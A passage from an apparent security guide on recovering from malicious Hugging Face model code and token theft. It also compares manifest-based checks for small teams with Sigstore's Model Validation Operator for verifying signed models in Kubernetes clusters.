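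4. Rebuild the machine from a clean image. Removing the malware is less reliable, as the self-restarting Qwen2 miner showed.
5. Download cached models again or check them against manifests from elsewhere, and discard the old cache of custom code.
6. Report the repository to Hugging Face, and search internal mirrors for the file's digest.

Hugging Face tokens are easy to steal this way because the hf command saves them by default in ~/.cache/huggingface, next to the downloaded models. According to Hugging Face, running hf auth logout deletes the tokens stored on the machine. An attacker who has already copied a token can still use it, so the owner has to cancel it in the account's settings. A token in the HF_TOKEN environment variable also has to be cancelled there.

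### A small team and a cluster

A small team can do all of this with a few short scripts. If it has time for only part of the routine, it should pin a commit, download only the ten named files, save a manifest, and have the service check that manifest and load the model offline. Those steps need no new servers or signing keys. But they depend on everyone using them, and a colleague in a hurry can start a second service that loads straight from the Hub.

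A company with many services can enforce the check centrally. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, a program that checks a model's signature before a container using the model starts. The company's reviewers sign each approved folder, and the operator's configuration names the signer to accept. Sigstore also documents a `--trust_config` option for signing with a private Sigstore service, which keeps the reviewers' identities out of the public log.

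| | Small team | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Record of approval | A manifest in the deployment repository | A signature by a named reviewer |
| Where the check runs | In each service's start-up script | In a separate container that runs before the service |
| How someone could avoid it | By leaving out the script | By starting a service that the operator doesn't cover |
| Main cost | Discipline | Running the operator, and managing keys or identities |
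| If the checking system breaks | One service fails to start | Many services may fail to start |

The operator checks only workloads that carry its label, so the company needs another rule that rejects any model service without that label. The company also needs the read-only mount, because the operator's check finishes before the service loads the files.

CoSAI recommends that such systems check the signer's identity against the company's deployment policy before verifying the files. The policy can also contain rules that signatures don't cover, such as a ban on pickle files. A cluster can apply that ban to every service at once, while a small team applies it by keeping pickle files out of files.txt.
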